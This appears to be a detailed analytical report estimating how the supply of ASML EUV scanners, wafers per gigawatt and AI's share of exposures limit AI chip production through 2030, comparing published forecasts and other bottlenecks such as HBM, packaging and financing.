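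Energy efficiency has historically improved at about the same rate as performance per area. Rahman, in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, finds that the efficiency of leading chips doubled every two years. If efficiency kept rising 1.40 times a year and compute per wafer 1.35 times, the power drawn by a wafer's worth of chips would fall by about 4 percent a year. Over four years, the gigawatt ceiling would shrink by 13 percent while the computing ceiling more than tripled. TSMC's process improvements provide only about 15 percent a year of the efficiency gain, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC claims 4.2X efficiency gain over a decade from N7 to A14*, so chip designers have to provide the rest.

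Estimating how much AI the chips can train or run requires a production ceiling in H100-equivalents or a similar unit, or at least one stated for a specific chip.

### Can 55,000 wafers per gigawatt be right?

The GPU wafers in the last table come to about a third of Patel's 55,000. A gigawatt powers 400,000 GPUs, which contain 800,000 compute dies. At 42 working dies per wafer, these take 19,000 wafers.

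Different assumptions about power can't explain the gap. Even if the entire gigawatt went to GPUs running at their lower setting of 1,800 watts, with nothing left for the rest of the rack, it would power 555,000 of them. Making that many would take 26,000 wafers.

Other N3 chips account for some of it. Each rack also contains 36 Vera CPUs, whose main die is as large as a scanner's field allows, and 36 switch chips that connect the GPUs. The next table treats the switch dies as equally large, which may overstate their size.

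| N3 wafers per gigawatt | 70% of large dies work | 50% work |
|---|---|---|
| GPU compute dies | 19,000 | 26,700 |
| Vera CPU dies | 4,800 | 6,700 |
| Switch dies | 4,800 | 6,700 |
| **Total** | **28,600** | **40,000** |

The table omits many smaller dies. Nvidia counts 1,296 chips in a rack, including memory. Subtracting eight memory stacks for each GPU leaves 720, of which the table covers 216. If the other 504 averaged 200 mm² and all used N3, they would add roughly 11,000 wafers per gigawatt. Some probably use older nodes, since Patel lists 6,000 N5 wafers separately.

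If half of the large dies fail and every small die is made on N3, the total comes to 51,000 wafers, close to Patel's number. Packaging losses could account for the difference because, as Epoch AI notes, a failed package can ruin good dies. Switches between racks and the signal processors in optical links also need wafers. A data centre may also devote whole racks to CPUs. Nvidia describes a standard group of 40 Rubin-generation racks with 1,152 GPUs, which fill only 16 of the racks.

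So 55,000 is possible, but only if several assumptions all shift the estimate in the same direction. Chiam and colleagues' figures imply about six Rubins per N3 wafer, which supports Patel's estimate, but they work at his firm and may well use the same model. If the six-per-wafer figure covered GPU dies alone, only about a fifth of the dies would work, which is hard to believe for a product in volume production. The figure presumably includes the other chips too, but neither source publishes the breakdown needed to settle the question.

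If a gigawatt needed 30,000 N3 wafers and its N5 and memory requirements stayed the same, it would take 1.5 million EUV exposures instead of 2 million. Patel's 700 scanners could then support at most about 276 gigawatts a year instead of 207.

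## How fast the ceiling can rise, and which assumptions move it most

Because the ceiling formula only multiplies and divides, the ceiling's growth is the product of the growth in each of its inputs. If every growth rate is a yearly factor (1.18 for 18 percent), then:

growth in AI compute = scanners × exposures per scanner × AI share × compute per wafer ÷ exposures per wafer

Exposures per wafer must include those on the memory wafers that go with each logic wafer. An estimate of growth in gigawatts uses the power drawn by one wafer's worth of chips instead of compute per wafer.

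The next table uses middle values from the earlier estimates. It holds the number of memory wafers per logic wafer constant.

| End of 2025 to end of 2030 | Change over five years | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Scanners in place | 275 to 755 | 1.22 |
| Exposures per scanner per year | 445,000 to 590,000 | 1.06 |
| AI share | 20% to 45% | 1.18 |
| Compute per wafer (8-bit) | × 4.5 | 1.35 |
| Exposures per wafer, including memory | × 1.55 | 1.09 |
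| **Ceiling on new AI compute per year** | **× 24** | **1.9** |

Better chips contribute more to this growth than additional scanners do. The ceiling in gigawatts rises by only about 34 percent a year, because the power drawn by a wafer's worth of chips falls by about 4 percent a year if past trends continue. More than half of that growth comes from AI's rising share. If the share stayed at 20 percent, the ceiling in gigawatts would grow by 14 percent a year and the ceiling in compute by a factor of 1.6 a year.

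### Why scanner growth slows

Patel's increase from 300 scanners to 700 in five years is growth of about 18 percent a year. Starting from 275 raises the rate to 21 percent but doesn't change how many chips the final 700 scanners can make.

Annual growth slows over the period that the average covers. Adding 70 scanners to an installed base of 300 increases it by 23 percent, while adding 100 to a base of 600 increases it by only 17 percent. Deliveries have to grow by the same percentage as the installed base to keep its growth rate constant.

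| Growth in scanners | Patel's deliveries, from 300 | ASML's plans, from 275 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 23% | 24% |
| 2027 | 22% | 25% |
| 2028 | 19% | 26% |
| 2029 | 17% | 21% |
| 2030 | 16% | 17% |

ASML's newer plans postpone the slowdown by about two years. The figure for 2027 is fairly safe, since Lapedus reports in *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production* that customers had booked nearly all of the 85 machines planned for that year by July 2026. The later figures assume 110 deliveries a year. To maintain 25 percent growth after 2028, ASML would have to ship 134 scanners in 2029 and 167 in 2030. It started building a second large campus in Eindhoven in September 2026, Xinhua reports, so deliveries may well keep rising after 2028.

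If ASML's output stayed at 110 scanners a year and AI's share stopped rising, the number of scanners would grow by 15 percent in 2031 and the ceiling on compute would rise by a factor of about 1.5.

### Low, central and high cases for 2030

The low case uses 600 scanners, about the number whose wafers would become finished chips during 2030 after allowing for installation and processing time. It assumes they work about as fast as the fleet did in early 2026. The AI share of 30 percent comes from Enverus, and the 3 million exposures per gigawatt is close to what results from applying ASML's 2030 exposure counts to Patel's wafer figures.

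The central case assumes that an average of 645 scanners will be working during 2030, as ASML's plans imply, and that each will run at almost exactly Patel's rate. It sets the AI share at 45 percent, halfway between Enverus's 30 percent and the 60 percent used in earlier examples. Its figure of 2.5 million exposures per gigawatt allows for more exposures per wafer, but also for chips that need fewer wafers per gigawatt than Rubin.

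In the high case, each scanner makes 900,000 exposures a year. Scanners with an average rating of 220 wafers per hour could do this at a dose of 50 mJ/cm² if they were available 90 percent of the time and exposed wafers for nearly three-quarters of their available hours. The high case also assumes that AI takes 70 percent of all exposures and that a gigawatt needs 30,000 N3-class wafers instead of Patel's 55,000, with no increase in exposures per wafer.

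| 2030 | Low | Central | Patel, at a 50% share | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanners | 600 | 645 | 700 | 700 |
| Exposures per scanner | 450,000 | 590,000 | 591,000 | 900,000 |
| AI share | 30% | 45% | 50% | 70% |
| Exposures per gigawatt | 3.0 million | 2.5 million | 2.0 million | 1.5 million |
| **Ceiling (GW a year)** | **27** | **68** | **103** | **294** |

The high case is 11 times the low one, even though no single input differs by more than a factor of 2.3. Each ceiling assumes a given AI share of exposures. If every exposure went to AI chips, the three cases would give 90, 152 and 420 gigawatts.

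### Which inputs matter most

Some inputs matter more than others because they are more uncertain. The next table shows how the central-case result changes when one input at a time moves to its low-case or high-case value.

| Input changed | Ceiling with low-case value (GW) | Ceiling with high-case value (GW) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI share | 46 | 107 | 2.3 |
| Exposures per scanner | 52 | 104 | 2.0 |
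| Exposures per gigawatt | 57 | 114 | 2.0 |
| Scanners | 64 | 74 | 1.2 |

The number of scanners affects the ceiling least, although ASML's delivery plans get most of the attention. If ASML shipped 130 scanners a year from 2028 instead of 110, an average of about 40 more would be in use during 2030, raising the ceiling by 6 percent.

AI's share of EUV capacity moves the ceiling most because so much of that capacity still makes chips for other uses. This share also depends less on engineering than the other inputs do, and Kearl expects far less existing capacity to move to AI than Chiam and colleagues do.

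The evidence on exposures per scanner is poor. Chen's *ASML H2 2021 EUV update at SPIE* reports that 92 to 102 scanners exposed about 11 million wafers in the second quarter of 2021, an annual rate of roughly 450,000 each. In *Assessing EUV Wafer Output*, Chen (2023) calculates from ASML's later totals that each scanner averaged 904 wafers a day at the end of 2022, or 330,000 a year. ASML was shipping faster machines by then, so a higher rated speed doesn't guarantee more exposures. The 2021 quarter may also have been unusually good, because Chen's later calculation shows the average passing 1,000 wafers a day in only a couple of quarters.

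Chen considers two main explanations for the low numbers. One is that scanners ran at 120 wafers per hour or more but were idle over 60 percent of the time. The other is that they were busy but slow because chipmakers used very high doses, possibly above 100 mJ/cm². If scanners were idle, chipmakers could put them to work during a shortage, which would make the high case's 900,000 exposures believable for 2030. If they were slow, more demand would barely raise output, and even the central case might be too high.

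Faster scanners will arrive too late to change the 2030 figure much. Even if every scanner delivered that year were 50 percent faster than the rest, the average speed of all 755 would rise by only 7 percent, and many of the new ones would not yet be installed.

Exposures per gigawatt combines several uncertain numbers. The next table changes them one by one, starting from Patel's 2 million.

| Change to Patel's figures | Exposures per gigawatt | Effect on the ceiling |
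|---|---|---|
| 30,000 N3 wafers instead of 55,000 | 1.50 million | +33% |
| Half as many DRAM wafers | 1.59 million | +26% |
| 27.5 exposures per N3-class wafer instead of 20 | 2.41 million | −17% |
| 8.5 exposures per DRAM wafer instead of 4.8 | 2.63 million | −24% |

Memory matters about as much as logic. ASML's Mike Lercel told SemiWiki that a DRAM chip has about eight critical layers and that some could eventually need more than one exposure, bringing the total to as many as ten. At ten exposures per DRAM wafer, the memory in a gigawatt would need more scanner time than all the logic does now. Logic chips will probably need more EUV layers too. ASML expects an increase at A14 and a larger one at A10, the node after it, according to Futurum Group's *ASML Q4 FY 2025 Earnings*.

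### Errors that move together

In the low and high cases, all four inputs are wrong in the same direction. If the errors were independent, some would usually cancel. Combining them on that basis (by adding the squares of their logarithms and taking the square root) gives a range of about 40 to 150 gigawatts around the central estimate of 68.

The assumptions aren't fully independent, though. Strong demand for AI chips would raise AI's share and give chipmakers reason to keep scanners busy, buy upgrades and delay retirements. It would also give ASML more orders to justify expanding. Weak demand would have the opposite effects. This makes very high and very low results more likely than the narrower range suggests.

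Processes with fewer exposures tend to use a higher dose, which makes each exposure slower and partly offsets the time saved. On the illustrative doses used earlier, an N3B wafer takes 410 seconds (25 exposures at 16.4 seconds each) and an N3E wafer takes 372 seconds (19 at 19.6 seconds). An analyst who treats count and speed as separate uncertainties will also consider 19 fast exposures (312 seconds) and 25 slow ones (490 seconds), which widens the 10 percent difference between the two processes to a range of 57 percent.

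Estimates of wafers per scanner avoid this problem because they include both numbers. The older SemiAnalysis rule gives 18,000 N3 wafers per scanner per year, and Patel's inputs give 29,550. Patel therefore assumes that a scanner now produces 64 percent more N3 wafers than his own firm once estimated. Better uptime and faster machines could explain much of the increase, and so could TSMC's change from N3B to N3E.

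The exposure rate and the scanner count also have to cover the same set of machines. Patel's rate applies to installed scanners, and the lower rate applies to all scanners delivered. Either pair gives about 380 million exposures in 2030, but mixing the pairs gives 414 million or 348 million.

### Why the published estimates differ

Scanners per gigawatt is the easiest figure to compare, because it doesn't depend on how many machines ASML will build. Values calculated from published numbers range from less than half a scanner to more than eight.

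| | Exposures per scanner per year | Exposures per gigawatt | Scanners per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| fernandovd | 1,640,000 | 0.7 million | 0.43 |
| Bernstein's wafers, with Patel's exposures | 591,000 | 0.58 million | 1.0 |
| Patel | 591,000 | 2.0 million | 3.4 |
| Central case | 590,000 | 2.5 million | 4.2 |
| Enverus, if it assumes 700 scanners | not public | not public | 8.4 |

The lowest figure comes from a former ASML engineer, fernandovd, in *Terafab*. The article tests Elon Musk's plan, announced in March 2026, for a chip factory that would make 1 terawatt (1,000 gigawatts) of AI compute a year. It concludes that this would take about 430 scanners, an eighth of what Patel's ratio implies. The two estimates differ by a factor of 2.8 in exposures per scanner and 2.9 in exposures per gigawatt, so the two assumptions contribute almost equally to the gap.

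Patel's estimate of exposures per scanner is much closer to past performance than fernandovd's. fernandovd multiplies the 3800E's rated 220 wafers per hour by 85 percent uptime, without allowing for higher doses or time spent waiting. The result is at least four times the average that ASML's scanners achieved in 2022. The article's proposal for a realistic Terafab, 50 to 100 gigawatts a year with 80 to 160 scanners, implies 1.6 scanners per gigawatt, nearly four times its earlier ratio.

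A check against 2025 also favours Patel's ratio over fernandovd's. The compute forecast for the scenario Europe 2031, which builds on AI 2027's compute forecast, puts the capacity of the world's AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026. With 275 scanners and an AI share of 15 to 20 percent, fernandovd's ratio would mean factories made 95 to 130 gigawatts of AI chips in 2025 alone. Patel's ratio gives 12 to 16 gigawatts, which is plausible.

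Fernandovd's lower figure for exposures per gigawatt has some support. The investment research firm Bernstein estimated that a terawatt would require 22.4 million wafers for GPUs, 2.7 million for CPUs and 15.8 million for HBM, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Elon Musk's TeraFab*. That is about 25,000 logic wafers per gigawatt, compared with Patel's 61,000. GPUs account for 22,400 of Bernstein's wafers per gigawatt, which is within the range of 19,000 to 27,000 calculated earlier from Rubin's die size. Patel's total also covers switches, optical links and other chips that Bernstein leaves out, but the gap is another reason to suspect that his figure is on the high side.

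Bernstein's memory figure is harder to believe. It amounts to 16,000 DRAM wafers per gigawatt, compared with Patel's 170,000. Bernstein counts only HBM, so for both figures to be right, ordinary server memory would have to account for nine-tenths of Patel's wafers. That seems very unlikely because HBM needs three to four times as much wafer area per bit. Bernstein calls the calculation "very rough", according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's Terafab semiconductor project could cost $5 trillion, Bernstein claims*. With Bernstein's logic wafers and Patel's memory wafers, a gigawatt would need about 1.3 million exposures, or 2.2 scanners.

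Enverus is at the other extreme, with an estimate of 25 gigawatts to Patel's 200. Applying the 30 percent AI share that Haubert reports would lower Patel's figure to 60 gigawatts. That accounts for most of the difference, but 60 gigawatts is still 2.4 times Enverus's estimate.

More pessimistic inputs could account for the remainder. If we start from 62 gigawatts (30 percent of Patel's unrounded 207), reducing the number of scanners from 700 to 600 gives 53 gigawatts. Then lowering exposures per scanner to 450,000 gives about 41, and raising exposures per gigawatt to 3 million gives 27. None of these changes is extreme, but Enverus would have had to choose a pessimistic value for all three inputs.

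The likelier explanation is the difference in units suggested earlier, and Enverus's numbers support it. Enverus expects AI's share of exposures to rise by about a third from 2025 to 2030, while the world's total roughly triples. AI's exposures would then grow about fourfold, so 25 gigawatts in 2030 implies about 6 in 2025 if exposures per gigawatt stay the same. Enverus puts production in 2023 at 1.2 gigawatts, and a constant growth rate from 2023 to 2025 would give 2.7 in 2024. The three years add up to about 10 gigawatts, a third of the AI data centre capacity that existed at the start of 2026. If Enverus counts the rated power of the chips alone, those 10 gigawatts would fill about 20 gigawatts of data centres, much closer to the existing capacity. The same conversion would close most of the gap with Patel in 2030.

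### What can be measured today

ASML reports its deliveries every quarter. Because scanners take so long to install, most of those that will make chips in 2030 are already in place or in ASML's plans through 2028. Die sizes, rated chip speeds and TSMC's revenue by node are also public, and are enough to estimate AI's present share of exposures, but only to within several percentage points.

The number of exposures per scanner can be measured, but the public totals used in the estimates above end in early 2023, before the 3800E shipped and the AI boom filled the N3 lines. One new total from ASML would show whether busy factories get 400,000 or 600,000 exposures a year from each machine. Chipmakers know their exact doses and exposure counts but treat them as trade secrets.

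Other inputs for 2030 can't be known yet. Nvidia and its competitors haven't finished designing the chips that will fill data centres that year, so the figure for wafers per gigawatt is a guess based on Rubin. A14 isn't due to enter production until 2028, and its exposure count could still change, as N3's did when TSMC replaced N3B. AI's share in 2030 depends mostly on orders that customers haven't placed yet.

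## Whether EUV scanners are the limit that binds

A ceiling calculated from scanners is close to actual production only if nothing else runs out first. Patel expects scanners to become the main constraint in 2028 or 2029, because their supply takes longest to expand. A data centre takes less than a year to build (Amazon has done it in eight months), a chip factory takes two to three years, and he thinks ASML and its suppliers need longer still. His conclusion depends on four claims:

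1. ASML can't deliver enough extra scanners before 2030 to change the total much.
2. Nobody can make competitive AI chips without EUV.
3. Companies can expand everything else, including factories, memory, packaging and power, sooner.
4. Buyers will want, and can pay for, as many AI chips as the scanners allow.

### Can ASML build scanners faster?

A scanner has four large modules: a light source from San Diego, a mask stage from Connecticut, and a wafer stage and optics from Europe. By Patel's count each scanner needs about 18 mirrors, so building 60 scanners a year takes only about 1,100 mirrors, and the work is closer to a craft than to mass production. He guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss, the German company that makes the optics, do this work. fernandovd, who worked on the scanners' image sensors at ASML, agrees that money alone won't help, because doubling scanner output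 would require Zeiss to double its mirror production, which depends on polishers who need years of training. The suppliers of lasers and precision stages would have to double their output too.

Patel also says that the suppliers haven't really tried. OpenAI and Anthropic know how much compute they want, Nvidia plans for a little less, and companies further up the supply chain plan for less still because they have lived through busts. But a company can change its view of demand much faster than it can train people to polish mirrors, and ASML changed its view in 2026. Patel's March figures imply about 87 scanners in 2028. By July ASML was looking into making 110, and by October it was considering perhaps a dozen more, according to KSL's *Analysis-ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand*, a Reuters story. The total would then be about 40 percent above Patel's figure.

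In October Fouquet also told investors that Zeiss and the other suppliers were not what limited ASML, which contradicts both Patel and fernandovd. He had an obvious interest in reassuring them, but he admitted the same day that ASML would fall short of demand.

Buyers can easily afford to pay for speed. Doubling the $1.2 billion cost of the scanners behind a $50 billion gigawatt would raise the gigawatt's total cost by only about 2 percent. ASML will raise prices from 2027, with the full effect in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML struggling to keep up with demand for chipmaking equipment*. TSMC has resisted the increases, according to Hsiao (2026), *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint*. ASML also now demands down payments that Dassen calls "enough to hurt" if a customer cancels. Memory companies' customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK hynix's EUV scanners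 themselves, according to Epoch AI.

Deposits and higher prices make it safer for ASML and its suppliers to expand, but they do less to shorten the time expansion takes. The first phase of ASML's new site in Eindhoven won't open until 2029.

Extra deliveries also raise the total number of working scanners slowly. Delivering 12 more scanners in each of 2028 and 2029 would raise the average number working in 2030 by 4 percent. Raising that average by half would take about 630 deliveries between 2027 and 2029, about twice the 305 assumed so far. Patel was therefore too pessimistic about ASML's yearly output, but he is still right that the total for 2030 can't change much. His argument is much weaker for 2033, because expansion that starts in 2026 has time to add up by then.

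### Could AI chips do without EUV?

Dwarkesh Patel, interviewing Dylan Patel, proposed going back to 7 nm, which Chinese factories print with DUV scanners alone. He noted that at 16 bits, Nvidia's B100 is only about three times as fast as the 7 nm A100, and that part of the gain came from design improvements that a new 7 nm chip could also use. He guessed that the world can make about 150,000 wafers a month at 7 nm, similar to 3 nm, and that each would deliver about half the performance. On those assumptions, old lines might add 50 or 100 gigawatts.

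Dylan Patel doesn't rule this out, because companies may accept chips that cost more and use more power if compute becomes valuable enough. But he thinks they would lose far more than half the performance. With bigger transistors, each chip does less, so more data has to cross the slow links between chips. As evidence, he cites the 20-fold gap between Hopper and Blackwell. He says that putting more dies in one package helps, and that Huawei does it, but that large packages run into limits on cooling, networking and memory bandwidth. Chipmakers can also put more 3 nm dies in one package.

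The Hopper comparison is weak evidence for his side because it shows how much designers can gain without smaller transistors. Chips made at 3 nm can use the same packaging, but that matters little if every 3 nm wafer already has a buyer, because a company that can't get those wafers has to choose between a 7 nm chip and no chip.

A bigger problem for the proposal is the low output of 7 nm lines. A 7 nm chip with all of Rubin's other improvements would still lack the threefold gain in density, and perhaps the faster clock, so each wafer would provide between a fifth and a third as much computing. At 150,000 wafers a month, the 7 nm lines could match only 7 to 11 gigawatts of Rubin hardware a year (13 to 20 if a gigawatt needs 30,000 N3 wafers instead of 55,000), and only if every current 7 nm customer gave up its wafers. The chips would also need HBM, much of which requires EUV exposures.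 Old lines could add usefully to the ceiling, which has a central estimate of 68 gigawatts, but they couldn't replace EUV.

Other routes look even weaker before 2030. Patel expects China to have working EUV machines by then but not to make many. Using ordinary DRAM in place of HBM would deliver data 20 to 40 times more slowly across the same length of chip edge.

### The order in which shortages have appeared

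The main shortage in AI hardware has changed about once a year. The table combines accounts from Epoch AI, Patel and his host, and Chiam and colleagues.

| Period | Main shortage | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 to early 2025 | CoWoS packaging | TSMC expanded, and the shortage eased during 2025 |
| 2025 | Power and data centres | Developers installed gas turbines on site |
| 2025 to at least 2027 | HBM | All three makers are expanding but have effectively sold out |
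| 2026 | N3 wafers | TSMC runs its lines above nominal capacity |
| 2026 and 2027 | Cleanrooms | New TSMC factories open in 2027 and 2028 |
| From 2028 or 2029 | Scanners (Patel's prediction) | |

The earliest of these shortages, in packaging, eased quickly, which is consistent with Patel's argument. Packaging is simpler than making the chips, and TSMC can send some of it to outside firms such as ASE and Amkor. Chiam and colleagues say that TSMC now plans its packaging capacity around the supply of N3 wafers, since extra packaging lines are useless without wafers to package.

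N3 capacity ran short because TSMC didn't prepare in time for demand from AI. By 2026, Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Meta had all moved or were moving their accelerators to the N3 family, which phone and PC makers were already using. TSMC's capital spending passed its previous peak only in 2025, more than two years after the AI buildout began. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues expected the shortage to last two more years because TSMC lacked cleanrooms. AI is due to take 86 percent of N3 output in 2027, so little capacity is left to take from other customers. fernandovd doesn't consider cleanrooms a bottleneck, but gives no figures to support this.

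Shortages also overlap. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) describes HBM as perhaps the tightest constraint in late 2025, and points out that chip production grows only as fast as its slowest input. With more N3 wafers, accelerator designers would soon have needed more HBM. Memory makers had also lost their usual reason to supply it because, according to Chiam and colleagues, ordinary DRAM had become so expensive that its margins were close to those on HBM, or even higher. They expect HBM buyers to have to pay more in the 2027 contracts.

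Factories may not be able to expand sooner than scanner production, since a factory takes two to three years to build and ASML hopes to go from 65 scanners a year to 110 within two years. The better argument for Patel's view is that many contractors can put up buildings at the same time, while only ASML can make the scanners.

### What is short in late 2026

With demand running ahead of ASML's plans, Han Dieperink, chief investment officer of ASML shareholder Aureus, told Reuters that "ASML itself is now the bottleneck". But KSL also reports that TSMC, ASML's top customer, said in July that it didn't expect equipment supply to constrain its expansion. TSMC was nonetheless short of advanced capacity. Its chairman, C.C. Wei, said that same month that the gap was far larger than outsiders imagine, according to TechNews' *魏哲家解析 AI 市況，先進製程產能缺口龐大，未來數年迎接極佳營運前景* (2026).

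Both companies could be right. TSMC is ASML's largest customer and may get its scanners first, so the shortage would fall on other customers. Customers also order scanners for factories they haven't finished, and ASML is holding off on orders for 2029 and 2030 partly to check whether customers will be ready. But TSMC made its statement during a price dispute with ASML, when it had little reason to admit that it needed more scanners than it could get.

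TSMC is now building quickly. On its October call, it reported nearly 25 construction projects worldwide (张, *台积电法说会*). It has added another N3 factory in Tainan, which should start volume production in the first half of 2028, and has brought its second Arizona factory forward to the third quarter of 2027. It is also discussing whether it could use capacity at Musk's planned Terafab, on condition that TSMC runs the factory.

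These dates fit Patel's prediction that scanners will run short once the buildings are ready. The clearest sign of a shortage would be finished cleanrooms waiting for scanners, but in 2026 TSMC had too few cleanrooms for its scanners. Chipmakers may also be able to run their existing scanners more of the time. If idle time explains much of the gap between scanners' rated and actual output, the supply of scanners may not limit production until after 2029.

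### Terafab as a test case

Musk plans to use Intel's 14A process for his Terafab, which is meant to produce a terawatt of chips a year. He says the world's chip industry produces about 2 percent of what his companies will need. Two percent of a terawatt would be 20 gigawatts a year. fernandovd compares the plan with the supply of scanners, logic wafers, memory and packaging, and with the money available. The table adds a row for Patel's ratio of 3.5 scanners per gigawatt.

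| For 1 terawatt a year | Amount needed | Multiple of current supply |
|---|---|---|
| Scanners (fernandovd) | 430 | 1.3 |
| Scanners (Patel's ratio) | 3,500 | 11 |
| Logic wafers per year | 25–30 million | about 7 |
| HBM stacks per year | 4.8 billion | 12–16 |
| CoWoS wafers per year | 60 million | 40 |

By fernandovd's figures, scanners are the smallest obstacle and packaging is by far the largest. But packaging capacity is growing much faster than the number of scanners. TSMC's packaging capacity is on course to nearly double in 2026, and at that pace a 40-fold increase would take five to six years. The number of scanners grows by about 22 percent a year, so an 11-fold increase would take 12 years. If 430 scanners were enough, the world would have that many in less than two years, although other chipmakers would be using them. Whether scanners or packaging would delay Terafab longer therefore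 depends on the number of scanners needed per gigawatt, and Patel's ratio fits 2025 output much better than fernandovd's.

Some of the other figures need correcting, including fernandovd's estimate that 300 to 400 million HBM stacks will be produced in 2026. At eight stacks per GPU, even 300 million would be enough for 37 million GPUs, nearly twice as many AI chips as the industry had shipped in total by late 2025. That is hard to believe during an HBM shortage, so Terafab would probably need a larger multiple of current HBM production than the table gives.

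fernandovd says the 80 to 160 scanners needed for a smaller Terafab of 50 to 100 gigawatts a year equal two to four years of ASML's output, but at ASML's planned rates they equal one to two years. With Patel's ratio, the smaller plan would need 175 to 350 scanners, which is about two to four years of output. No other chipmaker would willingly give up that many scanners.

For the full terawatt, money would run out before scanners did. Bernstein estimates that the factories would cost $5 trillion to $13 trillion. The data centres for one year's chips would cost another $50 trillion, at Patel's figure of $50 billion per gigawatt.

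### The record of earlier bottleneck predictions

Dwarkesh Patel objected in the interview that people keep identifying a single bottleneck, concluding that AI compute can't grow past it, and then watching companies find a way around. The electricity grid is his main example. Dwarkesh Patel, in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive*, also recalls a famous bet between the economist Julian Simon and the biologist Paul Ehrlich. Ehrlich bet that a basket of metals would become more expensive in the decade to 1990, and lost, because high prices had led people to find more supply and use less. (In some other decades he would have won.)

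Dwarkesh Patel doubts that compute will follow the same pattern, because its supply responds much more slowly to prices and it has fewer substitutes. That seems right for EUV. Developers could replace grid power with gas turbines, but chipmakers can buy EUV scanners only from ASML. The record still suggests caution about forecasts made before buyers start paying more, and ASML's revised plans are a small example of why.

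Even a slowdown at the predicted time wouldn't prove that scanners caused it. Dwarkesh Patel estimates that AI labs' compute is tripling each year, and attributes this to better chips (1.4 times), new factories (1.2 times) and wafers taken from other products (1.8 times). He expects the last of these to reach its limit by the end of 2027. Growth would then fall to about 1.7 times a year, even if ASML had spare scanners.

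### Whether demand and money will reach the ceiling

Scanners won't limit production if buyers stop wanting more chips first. In 2026 demand clearly exceeded supply. Patel knew of AI labs paying as much as $2.40 an hour per H100 on two- to three-year contracts, although the chips were two generations old and cost about $1.40 an hour to buy and run over five years.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) finds that the number of tokens AI companies process has been growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them grows 3.4-fold. The levels of demand and capacity are much less certain than their growth rates. Epoch AI puts demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second and capacity in late 2025 at 500 million to 20 billion, depending on how much text each request contains. There may still have been spare capacity then, and tenfold growth can't continue for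 long.

The Information describes capital, not compute, as the main bottleneck. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes that capital is not the main bottleneck in the near term, based on nearly $50 billion of debt raised for Anthropic's data centres and chips. Lenders committed much of it before the company's revenue rose sharply in 2026. Google and Broadcom, which profit from the chips, agreed to cover part of the losses if payments stopped, but investors lent $4.5 billion at 8.5 percent interest without that protection.

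This is good evidence that companies can finance the next few gigawatts, but the ceilings for 2030 are far higher. At $50 billion per gigawatt, the central case of 68 gigawatts would cost $3.4 trillion a year, more than three times the nearly $1 trillion that Patel expects companies to invest in American data centres in 2026. His figure of 200 gigawatts would cost $10 trillion. Lenders were already more nervous by October 2026, when the cost of insuring against defaults by American technology companies reached a record, according to KSL.

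Under some demand forecasts, the supply of scanners would not limit chip production much this decade. The Information cites a projection by the consulting firm McKinsey that data-centre demand could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030. To reach that from about 30 gigawatts of AI data centres at the beginning of 2026, the world would need to add about 25 gigawatts a year, which is below even the low-case ceiling of 27. The projection looks low, since the United States alone was adding about 20 gigawatts in 2026, but it would be about right if yearly additions stopped growing soon.

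## Compute forecasts that use these ceilings

Few forecasts of AI compute start from the number of scanners. Most extend past growth or estimate how fast suppliers can expand packaging and memory. They use wafer or scanner supply later, either to slow growth after a certain year or to check the final total. Most give the stock of compute in use, which builds up over several years, so their totals aren't directly comparable with a ceiling on one year's production.

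### Epoch AI's reports on 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examined whether developers could keep enlarging their training runs at the current pace for the rest of the decade. Epoch AI named packaging and HBM, but not wafers, as the current limits on chip supply. It concluded from manufacturers' expansion plans and expected improvements in chips that developers could probably devote 100 million H100-equivalents to training by 2030, enough for a run of 9 × 10²⁹ operations. Its range was 20 million to 400 million, which would allow runs 5,000 to 300,000 times the size of GPT-4's.

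Leaving wafers off the list was reasonable for a forecast of this size. At 44 working dies per wafer, 100 million actual H100s would take 2.3 million wafers, about what TSMC made at 5 nm in 2025. The same computing power in Rubin chips would take only about 540,000 wafers for the GPU dies. The central case for 2030, a ceiling of 68 gigawatts, allows enough Rubins in a single year to match 200 to 240 million H100s. The scanner estimates therefore don't rule out any part of Epoch AI's range, though to reach the top, developers would have to use a large part of the world's compute for training.

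Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned in 2025, extrapolates from trends instead. It forecasts that the installed capacity of leading AI chips will keep growing by a factor of 2.3 a year, and mentions a chip shortage only as one of several things that could break the trend.

We can test that trend against the scanner ceiling. Epoch AI counted more than 15 million H100-equivalents sold by January 2026. If that total grew 2.3 times a year, it would reach about 965 million by the end of 2030, with 545 million added in that year. If the additions were all Rubins, they would draw 156 to 188 gigawatts, more than twice the central ceiling. But if chips became 40 percent more efficient each year for three years after Rubin, the same additions would draw 57 to 69 gigawatts, and the trend would just about fit under the ceiling in 2030. In 2031 the trend would require 2.3 times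 as much new compute as in 2030, while the ceiling would grow only by a factor of 1.5 to 1.9.

A slowdown in chip supply would severely limit the largest training runs. Epoch AI expects these to use 1,000 times as much compute in 2030 as in 2025, while total capacity grows only 64-fold. Runs can grow faster than capacity because the largest run in 2025 occupied only about 2.5 percent of the world's total. The largest run in 2030 would occupy 39 percent, assuming runs don't become longer. If capacity grew by a factor of 1.9 a year instead of 2.3, the 2030 run would need all of it.

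Since then, Epoch AI has mostly published measurements. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* finds that total capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. Sales growth has slowed since the 2023 surge, and Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* puts it at about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in total capacity will slow towards it. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Broadcom contributed to sales growth by doubling the computing power of its TPU shipments in one quarter. So far, growth has stayed slightly above the 2.3 times a year that Epoch AI projected.

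These figures are for rated speed. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year when 8-bit computing power grew 2.6 times. A limit on wafers would restrict growth in computing power more directly than growth in the capacity to run agents.

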